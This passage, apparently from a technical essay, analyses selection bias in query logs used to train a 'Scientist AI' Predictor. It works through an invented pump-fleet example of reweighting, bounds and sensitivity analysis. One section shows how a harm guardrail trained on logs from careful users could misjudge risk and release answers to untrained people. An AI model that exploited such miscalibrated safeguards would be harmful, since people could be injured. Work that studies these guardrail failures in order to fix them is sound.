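The error can also grow when a prediction uses the same mechanism several times. Suppose a pumping station has three pumps and needs only one to keep the water flowing. If the pumps fail independently, the probability that all three fail within the year is the cube of the rate for one pump. That is about 1 in 10,300 at a rate of 4.6%, and about 1 in 215 at 16.7%. A 3.6-fold error for one pump becomes a 48-fold error for the station, and the company could then buy backup pumps it does not need.

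A shared mechanism might also help correct the error. If the dataset includes the manufacturer's endurance tests, the same bearing mechanism has to explain both the tests and the log. A model that can represent why operators ask might attribute the extra failures in the log to the rattle that prompted the questions. If the model can't represent this, it may learn a failure rate between those in the tests and the log, and its forecasts for the fans will be worse than if it had not been trained on the log.

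### A guardrail trained on careful users

The guardrail is vulnerable because it uses the Predictor's estimates of harm. It calculates how much an answer would raise the log-odds of harm, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and withholds the answer if the rise reaches a threshold $\alpha$.

Suppose a system answers questions about descaling tanks with strong acid, and its first users are trained technicians. Of those who get an answer, 0.2% are injured, compared with 0.1% of those who do not, so an answer raises the log-odds of injury by 0.69. Among untrained people, the figures would be 4% and 0.5%, a rise of 2.1 in log-odds. With $\alpha = 1$, the guardrail should release answers to technicians and withhold them from everyone else. But if the log does not record whether users were trained, a guardrail that learned from it will estimate a rise of 0.69 for everyone and release every answer.

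The percentages are invented, and nobody appears to have tested a Scientist AI guardrail for this fault. Bengio and colleagues want the guardrail to account for uncertainty and recommend a conservative threshold to allow for estimation error. That should help while there are few records, but after 100,000 questions from technicians, the posterior may be very narrow and still describe the wrong group of people. Refusals could add to the problem if cases that looked risky seldom reach the log.

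If people instead mostly ask about the acid after something has gone wrong, the guardrail may overestimate the danger of answering and withhold useful advice.

### When the people asking change

The four training runs rest on the assumption that operators keep the same habits. In practice, who asks will probably depend on what a question costs, who has access and what people think of the system.

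Suppose the price falls, and operators start asking about 40% of the quiet pumps instead of 5%, mostly out of curiosity. They overhaul the same pumps as before. The fleet's failure rate is still 4.6%, but the log now contains 4,400 pumps with about 272 expected failures, a rate of 6.2%. A model that compared the two years' logs without accounting for selection would estimate that pumps had become almost three times as reliable. If the developers pooled both years, they would get 8.5%, which is wrong for the fleet and for the pumps in either year's log.

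The direction of the error can also change. The first users of a new system might be careful crews like those in the second pump fleet, whose log made failures look rarer than they were. If worried operators join later, the log could start to make failures look too common. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* found a similar reversal when it compared 34 German surveys of COVID-19 vaccination with a benchmark. Seven of the eight early surveys underestimated the vaccination rate, while most of the later ones overestimated it. These were different surveys, though, so the reversal need not mean that any group of people changed its behaviour.

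The bias can change even when people's habits of asking stay the same, because the world changes. Bradley and colleagues point out that the correlation between responding and being vaccinated grew in two large American surveys, but that this doesn't prove people had become more or less willing to respond. The same pattern of responding could have produced a different correlation as more people got vaccinated. Likewise, if a bad batch of bearings made more pumps rattle, the gap between the log and the fleet could change even if operators still asked about 80% of noisy pumps and 5% of quiet ones.

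This drift differs from the better-known problem of a system that trains on the effects of its own output. *LLM Biases* (Han, Hu and Zhang, 2026) analyses that problem mathematically for recommender systems built on transformers, the architecture behind large language models. When users increasingly follow the suggestions and the platform retrains on the resulting log, its recommendations can narrow to fewer products, and the least popular may vanish first. *Principled Synthetic Data Enables the First Scaling Laws for LLMs in Recommendation* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that each round of retraining would contaminate the next, but does not measure this. In one of its examples, a user loves jazz but the system offers only pop, so the log contains no sign of an interest in jazz.

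Hiding a platform's suggestions would stop them from shaping what users choose, but the pump log is biased even when every answer is sealed. Han and colleagues also consider unrecorded reasons for a choice, such as a user's mood, but model them as random noise. A rattle is more troublesome because it is systematically related to whether the pump fails.

The two problems could combine through the system's reputation. Suppose the fourth version of the Predictor gives every pump a 16.6% chance of failure. Operators who know that their quiet pumps seldom fail may decide it is useless for those and ask only about noisy ones. The failure rate in the log would then rise to 25%, and the next version's estimate would be even further from the fleet's true rate. Past answers would have influenced the new data only by changing which questions people asked.

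Drift also limits the use of a correction measured in the past. Meng suggests that the correlations from one election could serve as prior information for the next, which is reasonable if people's behaviour is fairly stable. Suppose the developers check one year's pump log against the complete repair files and find that operators were 4.2 times as likely to ask about a pump that would fail as about one that would survive. If they divide the odds of failure in the next log, recorded after the price cut, by 4.2, they will estimate a failure rate of 1.6% when 4.6% of the fleet's pumps fail.

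## Reweighting records by the chance of being asked

Dividing the odds of failure by last year's 4.2 went wrong because the price cut changed how often operators asked about quiet pumps but not how often they asked about noisy ones. A single ratio for the whole log can't reflect that difference. If the log records why people asked, developers can correct for each kind of pump separately. Suppose operators type in whether a pump is noisy, which makes noise one of the recorded features $x$, and the fleet is otherwise as it was before the price cut.

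The standard correction is inverse-probability weighting, which weights each record by the inverse of its chance of being in the data. This is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, except that operators rather than researchers determine the chances.

### Deriving the weights

Suppose the developers want to know how many pumps would fail if nobody overhauled any. Only the logged pumps that operators left alone are evidence about this. Let $\pi_a(x)$ be the chance that a pump with features $x$ prompts a question and then gets action $a$:

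$$\pi_a(x) = P(S = 1 \mid x) \times P(A = a \mid x, S = 1).$$

Operators ask a question about 80% of noisy pumps and leave a quarter of those alone, so a noisy pump has a $0.8 \times 0.25 = 0.2$ chance of being both asked about and left alone. They ask about 5% of quiet pumps and leave 90% of those alone, so the chance for a quiet pump is $0.05 \times 0.9 = 0.045$. Each noisy record therefore represents $1/0.2 = 5$ pumps, and each quiet record represents $1/0.045 \approx 22.2$.

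To see why this works, write $\mathbf{1}(A = a)$ for a number that is 1 if the pump got action $a$ and 0 otherwise. Among all pumps with features $x$, logged or not, the average weighted outcome is

$$E\!\left[\frac{S\,\mathbf{1}(A=a)\,Y}{\pi_a(x)} \,\Big|\, x\right] = \frac{\pi_a(x)\,P(Y = 1 \mid x, A = a, S = 1)}{\pi_a(x)} = P(Y = 1 \mid x, A = a, S = 1).$$

The chance of entering the log cancels. Averaging over the fleet's $N$ pumps then gives each kind of pump its share of the fleet instead of its share of the log:

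$$\hat{\mu}_a = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i:\, S_i = 1,\, A_i = a} \frac{Y_i}{\pi_a(x_i)}.$$

The 80 failures among noisy pumps left alone count as 400, and the 8.1 among quiet ones count as 180. That makes 580 failures in 10,000 pumps, or 5.8%, which is the correct rate. For overhauled pumps, the weights are 1.67 for noisy pumps and 200 for quiet ones, and the estimate is $(200 + 90)/10{,}000 = 2.9\%$. An overhaul therefore halves the risk, although overhauls looked harmful in the raw log.

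### Conditions

When people choose whether to join a sample, such weights require that joining be independent of the outcome, given the recorded features (Chen, Li and Wu, 2018, *Doubly Robust Inference with Non-probability Survey Samples*). For the pumps, the log has to record everything that affects failure and also affects either asking or overhauling. If operators also overhaul pumps that vibrate, and nobody logs the vibration, both estimates above will be wrong and nobody will be able to tell from the log. The digoxin studies showed how much error can remain after careful researchers adjust for what they can observe.

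Every kind of pump must also have some chance of entering the data, a condition statisticians call overlap. Chen and colleagues leave aside cases where some units are certain to stay out, calling the issue rather complicated. Suppose operators had never overhauled a quiet pump. The log would then show that overhauled noisy pumps fail 20% of the time, but it would provide no direct evidence about overhauled quiet ones. If every pump were overhauled, the failure rate could be anything from 2% to 92%. An engineer who is sure that an overhaul never does harm could lower the upper limit to 3.8%, because quiet pumps fail only 2% of the time without one. This narrower range depends on the engineer's knowledge and could not be obtained by reweighting the log.

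In the actual example, overlap barely holds. Only 45 quiet pumps had an overhaul, and each stands for 200. If none of them fails, which has a 64% chance, the estimate is about 2.0%. If one fails, which has a 29% chance, the estimate is about 4.0%. The method gives the correct 2.9% on average, but a single log of this size is unlikely to give that figure.

Chen and colleagues also assume that one unit's entry does not affect another's. Operators would violate this assumption if one breakdown led them to ask about every pump in the building. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues prove in *Recommendations as Treatments* (2016) that such dependence does not bias the weighted estimate, although their margin of error assumes independent choices.

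Finally, the developers have to get the chances right. Schnabel and colleagues give a formula for the bias that results if they don't. If a kind of case has a true chance $P$ of being asked about and the developers use $\hat{P}$, it counts for $P/\hat{P}$ of its true number. Developers who thought operators asked about 10% of quiet pumps, when the figure is 5%, would in effect count only half the quiet pumps. Their estimate without overhauls would be 4.9% instead of 5.8%.

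### Different weights for different questions

The same log can answer several questions about the fleet, and each needs its own weights.

| Failure rate wanted | Overhauled, noisy | Overhauled, quiet | Left alone, noisy | Left alone, quiet | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nobody overhauls any pump | 0 | 0 | 5 | 22.2 | 5.8% |
| Somebody overhauls every pump | 1.67 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 2.9% |
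| Operators ask about every pump and act as they do now after asking | 1.25 | 20 | 1.25 | 20 | 4.2% |
| Operators carry on as they do now | 1 | 1 | 2 | 22.1 | 4.6% |

Weighting the logged records only by the chance of being asked, $1/0.8$ and $1/0.05$, gives the same 4.2% as before. To describe current practice, developers should instead count each of the 645 overhauled pumps once, because the log already contains every overhaul in the fleet. The 200 noisy pumps in the log that were left alone stand for 400 in the fleet, and the 405 quiet ones stand for 8,955. These weights give the true 4.6%.

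Developers therefore need to specify the target population, including how actions are chosen in it, before they calculate any weights. A Predictor retrained on records weighted only for the chance of being asked would not be accurate about any of the situations its users are likely to have in mind.

### The cost of large weights

Unequal weights make an estimate less precise, because a few records dominate it. A common measure of the loss is

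$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of record $i$. The 605 pumps left alone are worth about 488 equally weighted ones by this measure, and the 645 overhauled pumps are worth about 56. These figures are not comparable with the effective sample size of 3 that followed from Meng's identity. That one counted the log's bias, while this formula assumes that the weights have removed the bias and measures only the loss of precision.

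Self-normalising the weights, which means dividing by their sum instead of by $N$, is a simple way to make the estimate steadier. Suppose that by luck the log contains 425 quiet pumps left alone instead of 405. The original formula then gives a failure rate of 5.9% and a survival rate of 98.6%, which add up to more than 100%. Self-normalised weights give 5.6% and 94.4%. Chen and colleagues note that survey statisticians prefer this version even when they know $N$. For a query log, nobody may know how many situations could have prompted a question, so developers may have no alternative. This method introduces a small bias, which Schnabel and colleagues found to be negligible in their simulations.

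Clipping, which caps the weights, can reduce the total error. Schnabel and colleagues' error bound likewise suggests that overestimating small chances can be worthwhile if it steadies the estimate more than it biases it. For the overhauled pumps, the added bias would outweigh the gain in stability. With a cap of 50 and self-normalised weights, the effective sample size rises from 56 to 93, but the 45 quiet pumps represent 2,250 pumps instead of 9,000. The estimate becomes 6.8%, so overhauls look harmful again. Clipping does the most damage when the rare records differ most from the common ones, as they usually do if people ask for good reasons.

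The doubly robust estimator adds a model of the outcome. Let $m(x)$ be that model's predicted risk for a pump with features $x$ under action $a$. The estimator averages the predictions over the whole fleet, then uses the weighted log to correct them:

$$\hat{\mu}_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m(x_i) \;+\; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i:\, S_i = 1,\, A_i = a} \frac{Y_i - m(x_i)}{\pi_a(x_i)}.$$

*Pseudo Empirical Likelihood Inference for Non-Probability Survey Samples* (2025) explains that the method has this name because its estimate approaches the truth in large samples if either the outcome model or the model of the chances of being asked is right. Suppose a crude outcome model predicts a 10% risk for every pump left alone. If the weights are right, the correction is $5 \times (80 - 20) + 22.2 \times (8.1 - 40.5) = -420$ failures, or −4.2 points, and the estimate is 5.8%. If the outcome model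 is right but the weights are wrong, the expected corrections are zero and the estimate is again 5.8%. If both are wrong, for example with a 10% prediction and equal weights for all 605 records, the estimate is 14.6%, the raw rate in the log.

This protects against a badly chosen formula, but both models use only the recorded features, so an unrecorded reason, such as a vibration nobody logged, would bias both. The estimator also doesn't make up for thin overlap. Even with a perfect outcome model, one more failure among the 45 quiet overhauled pumps would raise the estimate by two points. Developers could avoid that by using the outcome model alone and assuming that an overhaul halves the risk for quiet pumps as it does for noisy ones. That assumption is true in this fleet, but 45 records are far too few to check it.

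### Estimating the chance of being asked

So far the 80% and the 5% have been assumptions. We can use the log to calculate the overhaul rate among the noisy pumps people asked about, because it includes pumps that were overhauled and pumps that weren't. But we can't use it to calculate what share of all noisy pumps people asked about, because the rest left no record. The log would look the same if 6,400 of the fleet's pumps were noisy and operators asked about one pump in eight at random.

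Survey statisticians have the same difficulty with volunteer panels, and Chen and colleagues state that nobody can estimate the chances of inclusion from such a sample alone. Their remedy is a reference sample, drawn at random from the population, that records the features $x$ but need not record the outcome. They used two large government surveys to correct a volunteer survey by the Pew Research Center.

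The waterworks could pick 500 pumps at random and listen to each, without waiting a year to see which fail. About 50 would be noisy. Since each sampled pump represents 20 in the fleet, the fleet should have about 1,000 noisy pumps and 9,000 quiet ones. The chance of being asked about is then $800/1{,}000$ for a noisy pump and $450/9{,}000$ for a quiet one. Sampling error would add about half a percentage point of uncertainty to the 5.8%.

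With many features, simple counting is no longer possible, and Chen and colleagues fit a model $\pi(x, \theta)$ of the chance of entering the log. They choose the $\theta$ that maximises

$$\sum_{i \in \text{log}} \ln \frac{\pi(x_i, \theta)}{1 - \pi(x_i, \theta)} + \sum_{i \in \text{reference}} d_i \ln\big(1 - \pi(x_i, \theta)\big),$$

where $d_i$ is the number of units that reference record $i$ stands for, here 20. If the features of every pump in the fleet were available, the second sum would run over the whole fleet, and the formula would be an ordinary likelihood. The reference sample stands in for the fleet. With only noisy and quiet pumps to distinguish, the maximum falls at exactly 80% and 5%.

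Chen and colleagues point out that it is a mistake to stack the two samples and model which one a record came from. In the stacked data, 800 of 850 noisy records (94%) and 450 of 900 quiet ones (50%) come from the log. A developer who used these shares as the chances of being asked would get 13.1%, whereas weighting by the correct chances gives 4.2%.

The stacked data are sufficient if the developer also uses the design of the lottery. A formula that *Robust Bayesian Inference for Big Data* (2021) credits to Elliott and Valliant (2017) estimates the chance of being asked by multiplying the odds of coming from the log by the known chance of being in the reference sample. For noisy pumps that is $0.05 \times 800/50 = 0.8$, and for quiet ones $0.05 \times 450/450 = 0.05$. This approach is called quasi-randomisation because it treats people's own choices as a lottery with unknown odds. Its derivation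 assumes that the two samples share no members, but here about 40 of the 50 noisy pumps in the reference sample would also be in the log. If the developer deleted those 40 from the reference sample to remove the overlap, the formula would give noisy pumps a 400% chance of being asked.

The analyst can also avoid weights by using sample matching, which gives each pump in the reference sample the outcome of a similar pump from the log. For the fleet without overhauls, this produces about 20 failures among the 50 noisy pumps and 9 among the 450 quiet ones, a failure rate of 5.8% again.

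How far this carries over to a scientist AI depends on whether there is a list to draw a reference sample from. A waterworks has a register of its pumps, and a hospital has a record of its discharges. Somebody would still have to collect the features that matter, for instance by asking a random set of patients whether they live alone. There is no such list for the driver who asks about steering left, and a random sample of moments at the wheel would contain very few emergencies. A reference sample also goes out of date. After the price cut, the waterworks would have to recalculate the chances of being asked from the new log, and if more pumps had become noisy, it would also need a new lottery.

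### Recommendations as treatments

The closest precedent in machine learning is Schnabel and colleagues' work on recommender systems. People mostly rate films they expected to like, so a system trained on ratings learns from a sample skewed toward those films. To correct for this, Schnabel and colleagues weight each rating by the inverse of its chance of entering the data, both when they train a model and when they test it.

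They started with a well-known set of film ratings, filled in the gaps to get a complete table, and then revealed about 5% of it, with high ratings more likely to appear. One set of predictions gave five stars to some one-star films, and another gave five stars to the same number of four-star films. The true average errors were 0.102 stars for the first set and 0.026 for the second. The unweighted averages over the revealed ratings were 0.011 and 0.173, so the worse predictions looked better. The weighted averages matched the true errors to three decimal places.

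For real data, Schnabel and colleagues needed ratings of items that people had not chosen themselves. One dataset came from Yahoo, which had collected over 300,000 ratings of songs that users picked and had also asked 5,400 users to rate ten songs drawn at random. The researchers collected a second dataset from 290 online workers, who shopped for a coat in a mock web shop and then each rated 24 coats they had looked at and 16 random ones. They trained on the ratings of self-chosen items and tested on the ratings of random ones.

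| Dataset | Mean squared error, unweighted | Mean squared error, weighted | Reduction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Yahoo songs | 1.891 | 0.989 | 48% |
| Coats | 1.202 | 1.093 | 9% |

How the chances were estimated may explain part of the difference. For the coats, Schnabel and colleagues estimated them from recorded features such as the shopper's age and the coat's colour. For the songs, they set aside 5% of the random ratings, about 2,700, and used them to calculate how the chance of a song being rated depends on the score it gets. The second method can correct for unrecorded reasons for rating a song, as long as those reasons are reflected in the score. But the two datasets also differ in size and many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

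Schnabel and colleagues also found that rough estimates of the chances were good enough. In their simulation, weighting never did worse than ignoring the selection bias, however small the random sample used to estimate the chances. The test was favourable because the simulated chances depended only on the rating, as the estimation method assumed. The result may not hold if a developer's estimates leave out something that affected which questions were asked.

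A recommender system has an advantage over a query log because its operator knows every user and every item. Unrated items appear as empty cells in a table, so the coat study could estimate the chances of items being rated without a separate reference sample. Later work has looked for other sources of these chances. *Cross-Dataset Propensity Estimation for Debiasing Recommender Systems* (2022) takes them from a second dataset and assigns the average chance to any rating that dataset lacks. The 2026 analysis of language-model usage logs by Jin and Syrgkanis relies on a small randomised experiment, so it is closer to the Yahoo study than to the coat study.

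### Weights in large neural networks

A weighted average of 1,250 records is easy to calculate, but weights do not always have the intended effect on a large neural network such as a Predictor. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained image classifiers to tell cats from dogs, with 5,000 pictures of each, and made errors on one animal count up to 256 times as much as errors on the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how often the networks chose each label. After 1,000 passes through the data, most of the weighted networks were indistinguishable from unweighted ones. On average, 82% of the differently weighted networks agreed on the label of a test picture, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random starting points. The effect of weighting also faded when they trained a language model, BERT, to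 recognise paraphrases.

Reweighting can have little effect on a big enough network because the network can classify every training example correctly, leaving no errors to trade off. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, give a simple argument for linear classifiers. Giving an example a weight of five is the same as including it five times. When a straight boundary can separate the data, training ends at the one with the widest margin on both sides, and extra copies of a point do not move that boundary.

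Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, show that when a linear model can separate the examples, the weights affect only how fast it approaches its final boundary. Their bound on the remaining distance shrinks with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so going from a thousand steps to a million only halves the bound. The weights could therefore matter in practice for a long time. Xu and colleagues also prove that the weights do determine the final result when the model can't separate the examples.

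Later studies suggest several ways to preserve the effect:

- Stopping early helps. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on four handwritten digits, two of them with 100 examples each and two with only 10. Without weights the network could not tell the rare digits apart until step 183. With weights it had made balanced progress on all four by step 70. In their mathematical model of this process, the end point is the same either way.
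- Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, restores some of the effect, and *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) found the same in a small replication. The strength of the correction then depends on the size of the penalty, which has nothing to do with anybody's chance of being asked.
- Wang and colleagues blame the usual loss functions, which fall off exponentially as a network becomes more confident. With a loss that falls off more slowly, weights kept their effect and improved test accuracy by up to 9% over weighted cross-entropy, the usual loss.
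- Developers can retrain only the network's last layer. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, show that weights work there but have to be larger than usual. If a fifth of the examples belong to the rare class and there is one parameter for every five examples, the weight that equalises the two error rates is 7 instead of 4.

All of these studies tested whether a classifier picks the right label, while a Predictor has to return the right probability. The difference matters because Wang and colleagues get their best theoretical guarantee by cubing the weights, and cubing the pump weights would give 2.2% instead of 5.8%.

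The pump records are also not separable, because noisy pumps with identical records sometimes fail and sometimes don't. A model therefore has to predict an average of those outcomes, and the weights determine which average. But a real log would include times, names and free text that make nearly every record unique. A large network could memorise which of those pumps failed, and the effect of the weights might then fade as it did for the cats and dogs.

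### Weights and the posterior

The Predictor raises a different problem, since its target is a posterior and not a set of labels. One training objective that meets the requirements of Bengio and colleagues is

$$J(Q) = \sum_{(x, y)} \lambda(x, y)\; d\big(Q(y \mid x),\, P_n(y \mid x)\big),$$

where $d$ measures the distance between two probabilities and $\lambda$ is how often training uses a query. Any positive $\lambda$ has its minimum in the same place. If developers train ten times as often on questions about quiet pumps, $Q$ gets close to the posterior sooner for those pumps, but the posterior stays where it was.

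Repeating records in the dataset, the most common way of implementing weights, should not help either. A Bayesian who already knows that pump 17 failed learns nothing more about pumps from a second copy of that record, so an exact posterior would not change.

Deleting records at random does work. Suppose the developers keep all 405 quiet pumps that operators left alone, but only 45 of the 200 noisy ones, chosen by lottery. Every pump, noisy or quiet, then has the same 4.5% chance of being in this part of the data. The remaining 450 records contain about 26 failures, or 5.8%, and a model that doesn't correct for selection gives the right answer. Stromberg and colleagues note that deletion still works in very large networks where weights have failed. The drawback is that 155 records are discarded. The loss is much worse for overhauled pumps, where only about 50 of 645 records would remain.

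Developers could instead put the weights into the posterior itself. Savitsky and Toth, in *Bayesian Estimation Under Informative Sampling* (2015), raise each record's likelihood to the power of its weight:

$$p_w(\theta \mid \text{data}) \propto p(\theta) \prod_i p(y_i \mid x_i, \theta)^{w_i}.$$

They call the result a pseudo-posterior. In their tests it came much closer to the posterior from the full population than an unweighted analysis did, although a simple random sample of the same size came closer still. The scale of the weights needs care because it affects the uncertainty of the estimate. With weights of 5 and 22.2, the 605 pumps left alone count as 10,000, and a model with a single failure rate would estimate that rate at 5.8% with a standard deviation of 0.23 percentage points. If the weights add up to 605, the estimate is still 5.8%, but the standard deviation is a more realistic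 0.95 points.

A pseudo-posterior differs from the beliefs one would reach by conditioning on the log, and Bengio and colleagues state their safety theorem in terms of $P_n$. Weights that depend only on past data should preserve the symmetry behind consequence-invariance, but nobody appears to have worked through the argument with a pseudo-posterior as the target.

*Fully Bayesian Estimation Under Informative Sampling* (2017) proposes modeling the outcome and the chance of inclusion jointly, and reports more precise estimates than the pseudo-posterior gives. Joint modeling needs no weights, and it fits the Scientist AI better because the AI's posterior already conditions on which statements ended up in the dataset. The log already supports correct predictions when a pump's noise is part of the question. It misleads only when the question leaves the noise out, because the Predictor then has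 to estimate how common noisy pumps are.

A reference sample could supply that number as ordinary data. The developers would add records such as "pump 212, drawn by lottery on 3 March, was quiet", and the model would have to represent that a lottery chose these pumps while operators chose the others. If one of ten pumps drawn by lottery turned out to be noisy, that result would favour a fleet with 10% noisy pumps over one with 64% by about 600 to 1.

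## What can be done when the reasons for asking are not recorded

If operators do not log the noise, every pump in the fleet has the same recorded features and therefore the same weight. Weighting then does not change the estimated failure rate without overhauls. It stays at 14.6%, the raw rate among the 605 logged pumps that operators left alone (88.1 expected failures), while the true rate is 5.8%. To get closer to the true rate, developers have to add either data or an assumption about the missing reason.

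### Asking people why they ask

Before showing an answer, the system could ask each user why they want to know and what they plan to do. If operators state their plans first, developers can tell which overhauls the operators had already decided on and which the answer prompted.

Knowing what the operators planned to do with a pump does not replace knowing why they asked about it, though. They planned to leave all 605 of these pumps alone, yet a third were noisy. The reason also has to be something an inspector could check on a pump nobody asked about. The waterworks can listen to a random sample of pumps and find that 10% rattle, so "It rattles" works as a reason. "I had a bad feeling about it" does not, because nobody has any feeling about a pump they never considered.

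Incomplete replies can leave most of the error in place. Suppose operators report the rattle for only half of the noisy pumps and choose "routine check" for the rest. Among the pumps left alone, the log then has 100 marked as noisy, with 40 failures, and 505 marked as routine, with 48.1 failures. Combining these failure rates with the inspection gives an estimate of $0.1 \times 40\% + 0.9 \times 9.5\% = 12.6\%$, so recording half of the reasons removes less than a quarter of the error. If operators report nine rattles in ten, the estimate falls to 7.4%.

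People's motives may also affect what they report. An operator could invent a rattle to get an overhaul approved, or leave out a real one after skipping the last greasing. *Causal Inference With Outcome-Dependent Missingness And Self-Censoring* (2023) discusses a similar difficulty in a hypothetical survey about condom use, where some people decline to answer because of their opinion of condoms. Payments can encourage such people to reply but cannot guarantee it. Developers could store a stated reason as a communication act, but the Predictor would need evidence about how often such claims are true, such as inspections of some of the pumps.

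### Worst-case bounds

Developers who are unwilling to assume anything about the missing pumps can still calculate a range. At one extreme, none of the other 9,395 pumps would fail without an overhaul, and at the other, all of them would:

$$\frac{88.1}{10{,}000} = 0.9\% \;\le\; P(\text{failure without overhauls}) \;\le\; \frac{88.1 + 9{,}395}{10{,}000} = 94.8\%.$$

The economist Charles Manski developed this approach, known as partial identification, from 1989 onwards. The width of the range equals the share of cases whose outcome is missing (Manski 2026, *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*), which is 94 percentage points here. The usual alternative is to assume that the missing cases resemble the observed ones, but Manski considers this rarely credible outside an ideal randomised experiment.

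Such ranges have never been popular. The statistician William Cochran used the idea for surveys in the 1950s and gave it up because the results were often too conservative, according to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023). The same textbook shows why the method is little help in learning about causes. Even if the waterworks had an outcome for every pump, the range for the effect of an overhaul would be 100 points wide and would include zero.

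*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) points out that only different and better data, such as data with fewer gaps, can narrow the range. If the waterworks adds its complete repair files, the only unknown outcomes are what would have happened to the 645 overhauled pumps without the overhaul, and the range shrinks to between 3.4% and 9.8%. If an engineer is also sure that overhauls never do harm, the lower limit rises to 4.6%.

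The difference can change a decision. Suppose a breakdown costs ten times as much as an overhaul, and an overhaul halves the risk. Overhauling every pump then saves money if more than 20% would otherwise fail. For such decisions Manski recommends minimax regret, which means choosing the action with the smallest worst-case loss relative to the best available action. With the log alone, overhauling every pump could waste at most 0.96 times the cost of an overhaul per pump, while overhauling none could waste up to 3.7 times that cost, so the minimax-regret choice is to overhaul them all. At the true rate of 5.8%, that would be a mistake. With the repair files, the upper limit on the failure rate is 9.8%, and the choice is correctly to overhaul none.

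Some assumptions that seem mild can narrow these ranges without reducing them to a single number. One is that people ask about the worse pumps, so that pumps nobody asked about fail no more often than the others. This lowers the upper limit for the noisy fleet from 94.8% to 58.6%. But in the fleet where careful crews ask most of the questions, it gives an upper limit of 2.7%, although 5.8% of the pumps fail.

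Manski also objects to choosing the simplest of several theories that fit the data equally well, because he knows of no good reason to believe that simpler theories are more likely to be true. This objection applies directly to the Scientist AI, whose prior favours short descriptions. When two explanations fit the log equally well, Manski would report the results of both, while the Predictor is designed to return one number. Developers could perhaps get a range by asking it for the probability under each explanation.

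### Limits on the hidden reason

A sensitivity analysis calculates how far the answer could move if the hidden reason had at most a given strength. In 1958, the statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that a genetic predisposition might explain why smokers get lung cancer more often. Cornfield and colleagues replied a year later that, if smoking were harmless, the predisposition would have to be nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers (recounted in Zhao, Small and Bhattacharya, 2017, *Sensitivity analysis for inverse probability weighting estimators via the percentile bootstrap*). Few people thought that likely, so the calculation strengthened the case against smoking.

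Paul Rosenbaum's later model considers two cases with the same recorded features and assumes that their odds of getting a treatment differ by at most a factor $\Gamma$. Zhiqiang Tan's version, the marginal sensitivity model, compares each case with the average for its recorded features instead. Let $e(x)$ be that average chance of being in the relevant part of the data, and $e(x, u)$ the chance once the hidden reason is known. Tan's model assumes

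$$\frac{1}{\Lambda} \;\le\; \frac{e(x,u)\,/\,\big(1 - e(x,u)\big)}{e(x)\,/\,\big(1 - e(x)\big)} \;\le\; \Lambda.$$

If $\Lambda$ is 1, there is no hidden selection, and if it is unlimited, the result is the worst-case range. In between, Bayes' rule implies that the failure rate among the missing pumps is at most $\Lambda$ times the rate among the observed ones, and at least $1/\Lambda$ times that rate. The same limits apply to the survival rates. For the failure rate without overhauls, this gives:

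| $\Lambda$ | Possible failure rate |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 14.6% |
| 1.5 | 10.0% to 21.4% |
| 2 | 7.7% to 28.2% |
| 3 | 5.4% to 41.9% |
| 3.9 | 4.4% to 54.2% |
| No limit | 0.9% to 94.8% |

An analyst can also read the table in Cornfield's way. To conclude from the log that more than a tenth of the fleet would fail, the analyst has to rule out a hidden reason that changes the odds by a factor of 1.5, which is hard when operators can hear the pumps.

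In this fleet, the right value of $\Lambda$ is 3.9. A noisy pump has a 20% chance of being both asked about and left alone, against 6% for the average pump. $\Lambda$ is only this small because operators overhaul most of the noisy pumps they ask about. The odds of being asked about are 4 to 1 for a noisy pump and 1 to 7 for the average pump, a factor of 28. (The factor is 76 in Rosenbaum's model, which compares a noisy pump with a quiet one.) If nobody had overhauled any pumps, $\Lambda$ would have to be 28, and the range would run from 4.1% to 88.5%. The waterworks would therefore learn little about its fleet from a sensitivity analysis if it set the limit honestly.

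The limit $\Lambda$ cannot be calculated from the log alone. According to *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025), policymakers choose it from their prior beliefs, but they can check it when a second source of evidence exists. The paper used an American job-training programme that had assigned eligibility at random, and took the bounds implied by that lottery as a benchmark. The check was to find the largest $\Lambda$ for which the sensitivity bounds were no more conservative than the benchmark.

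### Choosing an action despite a hidden reason

A range that is too wide for a forecast may still be good enough for a decision. In 2018, Nathan Kallus and Angela Zhou proposed choosing the rule for acting that does best in the worst case allowed by Tan's model. Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, object that this method must search for the worst case numerically, using inverse-probability weights that can make the search unstable, and that its bounds are wider than necessary. They derive a formula for the tightest bound on the outcome for each kind of case and each action, then average these bounds over the cases, so that only the best rule has to be found by search.

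Both methods can also start from current practice and recommend a change only if it would be better even in the worst case. Suppose a manager considers ending overhauls for the 1,250 logged pumps, of which 16.7% currently fail. If there were no hidden reason for choosing an overhaul, the manager could estimate from the log that only 14.6% would fail without one, and should end them. But if a hidden reason could change the odds of an overhaul by a factor of more than about 1.3, the worst-case failure rate without overhauls is above 16.7%, and the advice is to keep them. That advice is right, because 26.3% would actually fail without overhauls. The true factor is nearly 10, but the manager only needs to know that it probably exceeds 1.3.

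However, this analysis covers only the pumps in the log. Hess and colleagues assume that the data are a sample of the population the rule is meant for, and that something hidden influences who gets which treatment. In a query log, something hidden also influences which cases are in the sample, so developers who want a rule for the whole fleet would have to set a second limit on that influence.

### Reminders, outages and Heckman's model

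Sometimes an outside event, which economists call an instrument, changes whether people ask but has no other connection with the outcome. Suppose nobody overhauls any pumps this year, and the waterworks emails its operators to remind them that they can consult the AI. A fault in the mail system stops the email from reaching the operators of half the pumps, and this half has the same mix of pumps as the other.

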